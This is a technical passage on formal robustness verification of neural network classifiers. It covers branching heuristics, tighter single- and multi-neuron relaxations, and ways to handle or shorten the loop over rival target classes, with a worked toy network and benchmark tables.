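The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the search. BaBSR, a common rule, scores each unstable ReLU by using the current relaxation to estimate how much a split would improve the bound. FSB uses these scores to select candidates, tries one split on each and chooses among them. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as currently the best rule in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN. It also describes FSB as a special case of looking ahead before branching.

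Li and colleagues choose which ReLU to split by scoring how much each one loosens the bound. At the input where the linear bound is lowest, they measure how far each ReLU's upper line lies above its true output, then multiply this gap by the size of the ReLU's coefficient in the margin. In the small network, the second ReLU's coefficient for C is −1 and its gap at (0.5, 0) is 0.25, so its score is 0.25, which equals the difference between the bound of −0.05 and the true minimum of 0.2.

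Favouring ReLUs with wide input ranges can lead to poor branching choices. Li and colleagues compare one ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with another whose input ranges from −4 to 4. If the failure occurs where their inputs are 8 and 0, the upper line is 1 above the wide ReLU's true output but 2 above the narrow one's. Their score leaves out errors in the lower line because optimising α can already reduce them. Including those errors raised the average number of branches on one CIFAR-10 network from 578 to 43,855, over the images that both versions solved.

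The table shows the mean number of branches, with the mean time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

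Reducing the branches from 1,699 to 8 shortened the mean time by less than a third. A few hard images dominate the averages, since the median is at most 52 branches for every method on every network. On the Wide network, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR for 83% of images, yet its mean was higher because of a few very large searches. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was the fastest on three of them.

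### Stronger inequalities for one ReLU

Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of splits, or remove the need for any, but each bound usually takes longer to compute. The convex relaxation barrier limits methods that treat each ReLU as a function of one number, its own input z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead treat it as a function of all the numbers that are combined to make z. For h2 these are x1 and x2, and their theorem gives two upper limits in place of the triangle's upper line:

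h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5·x2 and h2 ≤ 0.5·x1 − x2 + 0.75.

The triangle's upper line is the average of these two limits, so it is never tighter than both. Using h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5·x2 in the margin over C gives a lower bound of 1.5·x2 + 0.2, which is at least 0.2 on the square, so C is certified without any split. The same method certifies the small network at every radius below 0.6, the exact limit.

A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them as cutting planes, constraints that a solver introduces only when its current relaxed solution violates them. Their method finds the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs.

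On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, the ordinary linear program certified 201 images at radius 0.026. Adding cutting planes raised this to 429 but increased the mean time per image from about 50 to 137 seconds. A faster version based on bound propagation certified 279 images in under 9 seconds each. Attacks failed on 842 images, so up to 413 robust images may have remained uncertified even with the cutting planes.

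### Cutting planes learned from the search

Ordinary branch and bound discards a certified subproblem without using it to help with the others. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), turns each certified subproblem into a constraint on the whole search. Suppose the verifier has shown that no adversarial example exists when ReLUs 1 and 3 are active and ReLU 5 is inactive. With binary variables for the phases, it can then require

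a1 + a3 + (1 − a5) ≤ 2,

which rules out that combination everywhere. The constraint may exclude real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already certified.

The constraint can also tighten relaxations in which the binary variables take fractional values, so it may help with subproblems that fix none of these three phases. BICCOS adds multipliers for such constraints to bound propagation, much as β-CROWN does for splits. An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, could use general cutting planes. BICCOS extends it to handle constraints on ReLUs that the search has since split, whose binary variables no longer appear in the original formulation.

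### Relaxing several ReLUs together

Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link the outputs of several ReLUs. If both inputs to the small network instead range from −ε to ε, the triangle relaxations limit the sum of its two hidden units, h1 + h2, to x1 + 2ε, which can be as high as 3ε. The true maximum is 2ε, because h1 and h2 can't both reach their maximum at the same input. The joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε holds for every input and gives this maximum exactly.

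Computing such constraints for every group of ReLUs takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* uses scores adapted from a branching rule to pick two or three ReLUs and computes joint constraints only for those. With this step added, the verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks within a limit of 235 minutes per query. Ordinary Marabou solved 202, and a version that built joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved 94. The added step reduced Marabou's mean time by 17%, but each mean covers only the queries that the version solved. Ordinary Marabou was faster on many easy queries, where the extra constraints were unnecessary.

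Multi-neuron relaxations can't fully replace splitting. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that they are not exact for every network, even when their joint constraints span finitely many layers. However, they require fewer regions for an exact certificate than single-neuron relaxations do. The same paper proves that rewriting a network into an equivalent one can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact, which is impossible in general for single-neuron relaxations.

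### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program can link all the neurons at once. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, write a ReLU with input z and output h as

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h·(h − z) = 0.

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z. To handle the products, the method introduces a matrix with an entry for every product of two of the network's values, and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite. This condition is convex, and any matrix of actual products satisfies it. Some other matrices do too, so the program gives a bound and not the exact minimum.

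The semidefinite relaxation is looser than the triangle for a single ReLU but gains an advantage when there are many. In a hidden layer of m ReLUs with d inputs and random weights of 1 or −1, the linear program's upper bound on the sum of the outputs grows as m·d, while the semidefinite bound grows at most as m√d + d√m. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, the linear program certified none of the test images, while the semidefinite program left 18% uncertified. PGD found adversarial examples for 9%, so at most 9% of the images were robust but uncertified.

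The computing time of semidefinite verifiers grows with the cube of the problem's size, which restricts them to small networks. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, used semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound that links neurons through the 2-norm, and added it to α-CROWN. The new bound needs only one extra parameter per layer and can be up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat n neurons separately. They applied the method to networks with up to 65,000 neurons and report bounds nearly as tight as those of the much slower semidefinite methods.

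## Why is there one minimisation per target class, and what does the loop cost?

Every method described so far bounds the margin over one target class. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 targets for each input, so a verifier needs K − 1 positive bounds to certify that input. The cost depends mainly on how much of the calculation the targets can share.

### Why one minimum can't stand in for another

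Each target needs its own vector c to compare the true class's logit with that target's logit. Averaging the K − 1 vectors and minimising once would be quicker, but a positive result would not show that the true class beats every target. At (1, −0.2), which the attacker of the small network can reach at radius 0.7, A leads B by 0.2 and D by 2.0 but trails C by 0.2. The average lead is about 0.67, but the network predicts C.

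The margins over different classes can also be lowest at different inputs. In the 2-norm ball of radius 0.25 around (1, 0.5), the margin over B is lowest at about (0.921, 0.263), the margin over C at (1, 0.25) and the margin over D at about (0.823, 0.323). In the square of radius 0.5, the corner (0.5, 0) is a worst input for all three, but not for the hypothetical class E. A leads E by 1.35 at that corner and by only 0.1 at (1, 1).

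Linear bounds also differ between targets. The verifier uses the second ReLU's upper line for C and its lower line for E, so it can't reuse C's linear function for E.

### The basic loop

Wan and colleagues describe a loop that works with any verifier that can handle a single target. Without their step for ordering the targets, it works like this.

1. Run the network on x0. If the network misclassifies x0, stop, because x0 is itself an adversarial example.
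2. Take the next target, form its vector c and run the verifier on that margin.
3. If the verifier finds an input in the ball with a negative margin, stop and return "refuted" with that input.
4. If the verifier finds a positive lower bound, go back to step 2.
5. If it finds neither, record the target as undecided and go back to step 2.
6. After the last target, return "certified" if every target had a positive lower bound, and "undecided" otherwise.

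The first step, checking that the network classifies x0 correctly, is easy to forget. Wan and colleagues point out that Neurify, one of the verifiers they tested, doesn't do it. On a network that misclassified two of 100 MNIST digits, Neurify counted all 100 as robust at the smallest radius.

The verifier must prove all K − 1 targets to certify an input, so if it proves 998 of 999 and runs out of time on the last, the input is not certified. The loop ends when a target is refuted, but continues after an undecided target because a later one may still produce an adversarial example. A user who only wants to measure certified accuracy can stop at the first undecided target, since the input can no longer count as certified.

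The standard test for verifiers combines all the targets in one query. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a format in which a robustness query is whether the network assigns any input in the ball to any of the other classes. Tools can differ in how they divide the query into targets. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct adversarial example, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and earns nothing for a timeout, however many targets it had finished.

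### The loop on the small network

For the small network at radius 0.5, the loop can first try the method that needs the least compute on each target, and move to a stronger one only when the bound isn't positive.

| Method | Bound for D | Bound for B | Bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.7 | −0.25 | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds | not needed | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| Branching on the second ReLU | not needed | not needed | 0.2 |

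Only C needs branching. It also has the lowest exact minimum margin, 0.2, compared with 0.25 for B and 1.7 for D, so its margin determines how close the input is to failing. If C's logit were 2·h2 + 0.2 instead of 2·h2 − 0.2, its minimum margin would be −0.2. The network would then not be robust on the square, and the proofs for B and D would have been wasted.

### Counting the minimisations

A network with 10 classes needs 9 minimisations per input, and one with 1,000 classes needs 999. The table multiplies the number of minimisations per input by the sizes of common evaluation sets given in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet are reduced versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

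| Dataset | Classes | Images | Minimisations per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 90,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10,000 | 199 | 1,990,000 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 999 | 49,950,000 |

These totals are upper limits, because a misclassified image needs no minimisation and one whose robustness is refuted may need only a few. One of the TinyImageNet networks that Ladner and colleagues describe classifies 41.21% of the images correctly, so the loop would run on 4,121 images and need at most 820,079 minimisations.

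Searching for the largest certified radius repeats the loop at each trial radius, so ten trial radii turn 9 minimisations into 90. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 3.57 seconds for CROWN on a four-layer MNIST network in the infinity norm, but they tested one randomly chosen target per image, so that time does not cover the full loop.

### Work that the targets share

Pre-activation bounds depend on the network and the ball but not on c, so the verifier can compute them once and use them for every target. With interval propagation, each extra target then adds only one row of weights in the last layer.

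Linear bound propagation needs a backward pass for each target, but it can process them all together. In their second theorem, Wong and Kolter replace the single vector c with the matrix

e_true·1ᵀ − I,

where 1 is a vector of ones and I is the identity matrix. Each column is the vector c for one class. The true class's own column contains only zeros, so the verifier can ignore it. A graphics processor can send the columns back through the network as a batch, much as it processes a batch of images.

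For the small network, the batch has three vectors. The table leaves out the constants.

| Target | Coefficients of h1 and h2 | After replacing the second ReLU by its upper line | Weights of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.375) | (0.625, 1.375) |
| C | (1, −1) | (1, −0.75) | (0.25, 1.75) |
| D | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

All three calculations use the same limits of −0.5 and 1.5 on the second ReLU's input, and the same first-layer weights.

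In a larger network, computing the pre-activation bounds can take far more work than minimising the margins for the target classes. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, with 3,136 in the first layer, 1,568 in the second and 100 in the third. If the verifier bounded the input to each ReLU separately, and each took as much work as one target, the nine targets would add about 0.2% to that work.

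This is only a rough count, because the work per row varies. The 3,136 first-layer ReLUs need no backward pass through earlier ReLUs, and without them, nine targets add about 0.5% to the remaining 1,668. A target's row also passes through every layer, while a hidden ReLU's row starts partway through the network. But a hidden ReLU may need two rows, one each for its lower and upper limits, while a target needs only a lower bound.

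The amount of computation also depends on the order of the calculation. Wong and Kolter's algorithm for these bounds works forwards through the network. They report that most of the computation goes into one pass for every input coordinate and one for every unstable ReLU, so the number of these passes doesn't grow with the number of classes.

The targets take a larger share of the work when there are many of them or when the other bounds take little compute. By the same rough count, 999 targets would add about 21% to the work for 4,804 ReLUs. CROWN-IBP gets its pre-activation bounds from intervals, so only the targets need backward passes. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) estimate that this method takes K times as long as an ordinary pass, up to a constant factor, and conclude that it can't scale to datasets with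 200 or 1,000 classes.

### Work that each target repeats

The total time for one input is roughly

S + C_1 + C_2 + … + C_(K−1),

where S is the time for the shared work and C_t is the extra time for target t. If S is much larger than the rest, adding classes hardly changes the total. If the targets share nothing and are equally hard, the loop takes K − 1 times as long as a single target.

Tighter methods tend to share less of the work across targets. With optimised slopes, for example, the best slope depends on the target. For class E the best slope for the second ReLU was 0.5, but for a target whose margin was h2 plus a constant it would be 0. Using one slope for both targets would loosen at least one of the bounds. A verifier can keep a separate set of slopes for each target and still process the targets as a batch, but it then has to update every set at each gradient step.

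Optimising the pre-activation bounds separately for each target can take much more computation. According to its developers' description in the competition report, α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds in the intermediate layers jointly with the final bound. Doing this from scratch for each of nine targets would mean running nearly the whole calculation nine times. Bounds optimised for one target hold over the whole ball, so they are still valid for the other targets, but they may not be the best ones for those targets.

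Branching can also differ between targets, as it did for B and C. If each target had its own search tree of the same size, the search would take K − 1 times as long as for one target. In practice a few hard targets may take up most of the time. A verifier can also build one tree for all the targets, but it must then keep splitting each subproblem until every target has a positive bound there.

Running an existing verifier once per target may also repeat work that the runs could share. Wan and colleagues note that their separate runs can't reuse intermediate results from earlier targets, and they leave such reuse to future work.

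### Memory

Processing the targets as a batch saves time but uses more memory. At each layer, the backward pass stores one coefficient for every combination of target and neuron. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 64 by 64 values has 262,144 neurons. At four bytes per number, one set of coefficients for this layer takes about 209 MB per image with 199 targets, and about 1.05 GB with 999. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the verifier can process the targets in smaller groups, which takes more passes.

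Xu and colleagues measured the effect during training. They compared CROWN-IBP with and without loss fusion, which treats the network's loss as its only output, so the backward pass bounds one number instead of K margins. The table gives the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set and the graphics memory used, with 256 images per batch.

| Network | Separate margins | Loss fusion |
|---|---|---|
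| CNN-7 | 56.05 s, 20.52 GB | 33.40 s, 10.34 GB |
| ResNeXt | 132.70 s, 43.68 GB | 55.84 s, 18.58 GB |
| WideResNet | out of memory | 74.78 s, 21.98 GB |
| DenseNet | out of memory | 90.79 s, 27.50 GB |

On the two networks where both versions ran, bounding ten margins took only 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as bounding one loss (loss fusion), because much of the other work was the same. On TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and 100 images per batch, all four networks ran out of memory without loss fusion. With loss fusion, training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Certification needs less memory than these training runs, which also had to store values for computing gradients.

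*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods, lists CROWN-IBP with loss fusion as needing four times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. This figure does not depend on the number of classes.

In principle, a single minimisation could also certify an input by bounding the loss. If the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + Σ e^(−margin for t)), stays below log 2 throughout the ball, the sum stays below 1. Each term is then below 1, so every margin is positive.

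But this condition is stricter than robustness. At (0.5, 0), the three terms for the small network add up to about 1.78, so even the exact maximum of the loss would fail to certify the square. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of classes grows. If 999 margins were equal, each would have to exceed about 6.9. Training avoids this difficulty because it only has to reduce an upper limit on the loss.

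### Measured times

The 2026 competition included networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs with 100 classes, and for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Both had a time limit of 100 seconds per image. A tool that handled the targets one after another would have had about one second for each of the 99 CIFAR-100 targets and half a second for each of the 199 TinyImageNet targets.

For some images, linear bounds alone rule out all 99 or 199 targets. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, removed the images that plain CROWN could verify because they were too easy. Training the networks with CROWN bounds makes such easy cases more likely.

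The competition also had 18 queries for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. Depending on the query, the attacker could change anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so these queries don't measure the effect of the number of classes either.

Ladner and colleagues also report how often α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on networks trained for certification. They tested 10,000 images per network. The last column shows the timeouts recalculated as a share of correctly classified images, assuming misclassified images never time out.

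| Dataset and radius | Network | Classes | Timeouts | Share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 10 | 658 | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 10 | 1,433 | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 10 | 134 | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 10 | 132 | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 200 | 236 | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 200 | 401 | 9.6% |

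The 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time without settling any of the images. The 200-class TinyImageNet networks timed out less often than the 10-class CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, but more often than the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. If time grew in proportion to the number of targets, TinyImageNet would take about 22 times as long per image as CIFAR-10, and we would expect it to time out far more often. The results suggest that other factors can matter more than the number of classes, but we can't isolate the effect of the number of classes because the datasets, radii and trained weights also differ.

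*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It verifies a CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 100 seconds per image, first for the original classes and then for broader groups, such as land vehicles and mammals. Confusing two classes in the same group no longer counts as a failure. The broader groups led to fewer timeouts.

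Merging classes in this way reduces the number of targets, but most of the time saved may come from removing a few difficult ones, because similar classes are often the hardest to separate. At radius 1/255, verification of the original classes found four misclassifications, although the network still reliably distinguished animals from vehicles.

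## How can the loop over target classes be shortened?

A certificate needs a positive lower bound on the margin for every rival class, but some classes take less computation than others. In the small network at radius 0.5, intervals ruled out D, while C needed a split. A verifier can save time by dropping easy targets early, starting with the target most likely to prevent certification, combining all the targets into one problem, or reusing results from one target for the next.

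### Discarding targets

The simplest test compares bounds on the logits. On the square of radius 0.5, D's logit is at most 0.3 and A's is at least 0.5, so D's logit is below A's everywhere on the square. Because this comparison is already a proof for D, the verifier can drop D before starting any slower calculation without weakening the guarantee. B's logit can reach 2.25 and C's can reach 2.8, so both stay in the loop.

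Comparing separate bounds on each logit fails to rule out some easy targets. At radius 0.61, interval propagation puts A's logit at 0.28 or more and D's at 0.52 or less, so the two ranges overlap and the comparison can't rule out D. The merged margin, h1 + 1.2, is at least 1.48, which rules out D without further work.

A verifier can also drop a target that always scores below another target. C's logit minus D's is h2 + 1, which is never less than 1. If A beats C throughout the ball, it also beats D, so the verifier can skip the comparison between A and D. B and C can't replace each other in this way, because C's logit is higher than B's only when h2 is above 0.4.

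Tjeng and colleagues drop a label when the upper bound on its logit is below the lower bound on some other logit. They compute the bounds first with interval arithmetic and then with linear programs, and they stop refining a label's bounds once they drop it. The table shows averages per image for five MNIST networks at radius 0.1, where each image has nine rival labels.

| Network | Training | Labels dropped | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
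|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Wong and Kolter's method | 6.57 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Adversarial | 3.14 | 546 | 135.74 s |
| Convolutional, 48,064 ReLUs | Wong and Kolter's method | 6.87 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | Adversarial | 4.77 | 55 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | Semidefinite bounds | 0.00 | 298 | 312.43 s |

The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but on the slower one the verifier eliminated fewer labels and left 4.5 times as many ReLUs unstable. Tight bounds help with both eliminating labels and stabilising ReLUs, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two on speed. Tjeng and colleagues didn't separate them in their ablation tests either, since they never switched off label elimination alone.

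Another of their results shows that verification can be fast even when the verifier drops few labels. On a network of the same architecture, trained and tested at radius 0.4, the verifier dropped only 2.67 labels per image, but the mean time was 5.07 seconds. The network had 173 unstable ReLUs. Almost half of the test images also had an adversarial example in the ball or were already misclassified, and the solver may have found many of these quickly.

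### Trying the most dangerous target first

One adversarial example is enough to end the loop, so the order of the targets matters when the network isn't robust. If an attacker can reach exactly one of nine targets, a loop in random order gets to that target on its fifth check on average. With 999 targets, it gets there on its 500th. A verifier that guesses the target correctly needs one check. A bad guess wastes time but can't cause a false certificate, because the loop has to prove that no target can be reached before it certifies the network. When the network is robust, the order therefore doesn't change the result or the number of proofs.

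At radius 0.61, the small network's lowest margin is −0.02 for C and 0.03 for B. Linear bounds can't prove that B's margin is positive, so a loop in alphabetical order would have to split the second ReLU to prove it before checking C. A loop that started with C could stop as soon as it found the input (1, −0.11), where C scores 2.02 and A scores 2.0.

Wan and colleagues compute linear bounds on every logit over the whole ball. They discard each target class whose upper bound is below the true class's lower bound, then sort the rest from the highest upper bound to the lowest. Sorting by the logits at x0 would take less time, but it would ignore the radius.

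They tested this on 100 MNIST images with three fully connected networks and three verifiers. One verifier was MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' software. The table shows its total times on the smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 24 neurons and classified 99 of the images correctly. The paper doesn't give a unit for the radius, but steps of 1/255, the usual spacing of pixel values, would fit the numbers.

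| Radius | MIPVerify alone | After discarding and sorting | Time for sorting | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.20 s | 2.18 s | 0.15 s | 96 |
| 3 | 275.48 s | 70.82 s | 0.20 s | 93 |
| 5 | 526.75 s | 348.12 s | 0.37 s | 85 |
| 7 | 764.89 s | 692.29 s | 0.44 s | 53 |
| 9 | 996.45 s | 971.56 s | 0.49 s | 37 |
| 11 | 1,217.51 s | 1,210.78 s | 0.51 s | 19 |

At radius 1 the method was 36 times as fast. Most of this gain must come from discarding targets rather than ordering them, because the loop can end early only on images that are not robust, and there were only three of these among the correctly classified images. MIPVerify alone took about 0.85 seconds per image, so the method's total time of 2.18 seconds would cover only two or three images. This suggests that, for most images, the linear bounds ruled out all nine rival classes and MIPVerify did not have to run.

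At radius 11, 80 of the 99 images were not robust. Ordering the targets should help most at this radius, yet the total time fell by only about 0.5%. Wan and colleagues attribute the small saving to more targets having adversarial examples at larger radii, but this should make it easier to stop after the first target. A more likely reason is that MIPVerify must compute pre-activation bounds, often with linear programs, before it can search for any target. On the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.52 seconds per image, computing the bounds took 3.44 seconds.

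Wan and colleagues' description of their baseline, MIPVerify, also doesn't match the original paper. They write that it treats all rival labels alike and looks for an adversarial example for each, whereas Tjeng and colleagues describe dropping labels as one of the two main reasons for its speed. In an example from MIPVerify's documentation, a single call covers all nine rivals of the chosen label, so the speedup can't come from replacing nine full searches with a few. It probably comes from discarding labels earlier, since MIPVerify drops a label only after bounding the hidden layers.

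On larger networks, the savings shrank sooner as the radius grew. With two layers of 100 neurons, the time fell from 1,034 to 61 seconds at radius 1, but only from 8,302 to 7,636 seconds at radius 5. With five such layers, the time fell from 3,803 to 2,741 seconds at radius 1, and both versions exceeded the three-hour limit at every larger radius.

The other two verifiers gave mixed results. DeepZ is an incomplete verifier that computes bounds and doesn't search for adversarial examples, so reordering the targets can't end its loop early. Discarding targets still saved 93% of its time on the network with two layers of 100 neurons at radius 1. At radius 7 and above, the new version was 4% to 5% slower on that network, because it could discard few targets and sorting them took extra time.

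Neurify became up to 24% slower on the largest network, but it certified more images in several settings, such as 49 instead of 44 on the smallest network at radius 7. Neurify stops after a fixed number of refinement steps, and Wan and colleagues believe that sorting makes it less likely to reach this limit. Running each target separately may also have helped, because each target then gets the full number of steps.

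### One problem for all the rivals

Instead of looping over the targets, a verifier can compare the true class's logit with the highest rival logit. Tjeng and colleagues do this by adding the maximum to their mixed-integer program. Let z_t be the logit of rival t, let l_t be its lower limit over the ball, and let U_t be the highest upper limit among the other rivals. The program introduces a number y and one binary variable a_t per rival, and requires

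y ≥ z_t and y ≤ z_t + (1 − a_t)(U_t − l_t) for every t, with exactly one a_t equal to 1.

If a_t = 1, the two inequalities make y equal to z_t. Since y must also be at least as high as every other rival's logit, t is the highest rival. If a_t = 0, the right-hand side of the second inequality is at least U_t, so the inequality has no effect. Minimising the true class's logit minus y gives the lowest of the K − 1 minimum margins.

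Combining the problems doesn't reduce the worst-case number of cases. With n unstable ReLUs, each separate problem has up to 2^n phase patterns, which makes (K − 1)·2^n in total. The combined problem has the same 2^n patterns for each of the K − 1 choices of the highest rival. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* puts the K − 1 extra variables in the exponent of its complexity estimate, but that overstates their effect, because only one of them can be 1 at a time.

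The combined problem can be harder to bound, though. On the square of radius 0.5, once the verifier has dropped D, the constraints for the small network are

y ≥ z_B, y ≥ z_C, y ≤ z_B + 2.8(1 − a_B), y ≤ z_C + 2.45(1 − a_C), and a_B + a_C = 1.

The table shows what happens if the solver relaxes the binary variables and then splits, beginning with the choice of rival.

| Subproblem | Lower bound on A's logit minus y |
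|---|---|
| Whole ball | −1.275 |
| B is the highest rival | 0.4 |
| C is the highest rival | −0.05 |
| C is the highest rival, second ReLU active | 0.2 |
| C is the highest rival, second ReLU inactive | no such input |

The first bound is far below those of the separate linear programs, which are 0.125 for B and −0.05 for C. When a_B and a_C can take fractional values, y can rise well above both logits. At (0.5, 0), y reaches 2.525, while the relaxed logits of B and C are 1.125 and 1.3.

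After the first split, the combined problem has an advantage because its subproblem for B only includes inputs at which B scores at least as high as C. This restriction raises the subproblem's bound to 0.4, which is above the exact minimum of 0.25 for B alone. The subproblem with C highest and the second ReLU inactive is empty for a similar reason. In total, however, the combined problem needs five linear programs, compared with four for the separate problems.

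A combined problem makes more sense than separate searches for finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example of any class. Once the solver finds one at distance 0.2, it can ignore every input further away, whichever class scores highest there. Separate searches would find a distance for each class, although only the smallest matters, unless the user passed the smallest distance found so far from one search to the next.

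MIPVerify combines the rival classes into one problem, so Wan and colleagues' tests also compare that approach with solving several separate problems. The separate problems took less time in every setting that both approaches finished. But the separate approach also discarded targets in advance, so the tests don't show that separating the problems is faster by itself.

The combined problem keeps the guarantee as long as it handles ties correctly. According to MIPVerify's documentation page *interpreting the output of find adversarial example*, the highest logit among the target classes must be at least as high as the highest among the other classes, within a small tolerance. A tie therefore counts as an adversarial example, which is the safer convention.

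### Reusing work between targets

The same pre-activation bounds hold for every target class, and the same splits can be used for every target too. In the small network at radius 0.58, linear bounds fail to prove robustness against either B or C, but splitting the second ReLU once is enough to prove both.

| Target | Before the split | ReLU active | ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.075 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
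| C | −0.29 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Suppose a verifier has to split the input ball in two to certify target B, and target C needs the same split. If it builds a separate search tree for each target, it makes that split twice. If it keeps the tree from B, it can start on C with the two halves and their tighter pre-activation bounds. Reusing the tree is always sound because the halves still cover the whole ball. It may not save time, because a split that helps one target can be useless for another and still double the number of subproblems.

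Optimised slopes are also safe to reuse, so the verifier can start the search for one target from the best slopes for the last.

Not every cutting plane can safely be reused for another target class. Some describe the network itself, such as the inequality h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5·x2 for the second ReLU at radius 0.5. This inequality holds for every input in the ball, so it can tighten the bound for any target. A constraint learned from a certified subproblem, as in BICCOS, may exclude real inputs, and the justification for excluding them depends on the target.

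Reusing such a constraint for another target can produce a false certificate. At radius 0.61, the margin over B is at least 0.03 when the second ReLU is active, so a search for B could add a constraint that excludes the active phase. If the verifier kept this constraint for C, it would check only the inactive phase, where the margin over C is at least 0.48. It would then certify the ball, even though C beats A at (1, −0.11). The verifier can safely share such a constraint only if it has proved the excluded subproblem for every target that will use it.

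α,β-CROWN can carry several labels through the same calculation and drop some of them between stages. The documentation of MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, lists a setting that removes the labels CROWN has already verified before α-CROWN begins to optimise the slopes. This setting is off by default. In the small network at radius 0.5, it would remove B and D and leave only C for the slower stage.

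### Training on one bound

Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues use in training, avoids the loop by bounding the loss instead of each margin. The cross-entropy loss is log S, where

S = 1 + Σ e^(−margin for t).

The method first computes an interval that contains each margin. On that interval, the curve e^(−m) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so replacing each exponential with its line gives an upper bound on S that is linear in the margins. Because the terms add up to a single linear function, one backward pass through the network bounds it, however many classes there are.

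For the small network at radius 0.5, the result lies between the bounds from intervals and from a backward pass for each target.

| Method | Backward passes | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each margin | 0 | 1.55 |
| Loss fusion | 1 | 1.40 |
| Linear bounds for each margin | 3 | 1.14 |
| Exact maximum | | 1.02 |

Xu and colleagues prove that loss fusion never gives a looser bound on the loss than inserting the lower limits on the margins directly, if both use the same limits. (They call the fused result a lower bound on S, but the inequality requires an upper bound.) In the table, loss fusion gives a tighter bound than the intervals it starts from, but not a tighter one than the three separate passes, which have better limits. Loss fusion could match or beat the separate passes if it used their limits, but computing those limits would bring back the loop.

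Their measurements support the claim that the number of classes hardly affects the amount of computation. The table gives training time with loss fusion as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | TinyImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| DenseNet | 4.11 | 3.80 |
| WideResNet | 3.85 | 4.77 |
| ResNeXt | 3.78 | 3.65 |

With 20 times as many classes, two of the multiples rose and two fell. Pure interval training is still faster, taking 112 seconds for one pass through the TinyImageNet training data with CNN-7, compared with 163 seconds for loss fusion. But loss fusion's tighter bounds reduced the share of TinyImageNet test images that were misclassified or uncertified at radius 1/255. The share was 0.65 to 1.43 percentage points lower than with interval training across all four architectures.

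Loss fusion also made it possible to train on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but the resulting WideResNet classified only 16.23% of the unaltered images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of only 8.73% at radius 1/255. Loss fusion shortens the loop only during training, because the verifier normally still has to prove that the trained network's margin is positive for each target class.

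### Verifying several inputs together

Verifying a test set also requires a loop over the inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier built on MIPVerify that shortens this loop by proving robustness over several balls at once. The inputs in a batch must have the same true class, and BaVerLy still handles the rival classes by taking their maximum.

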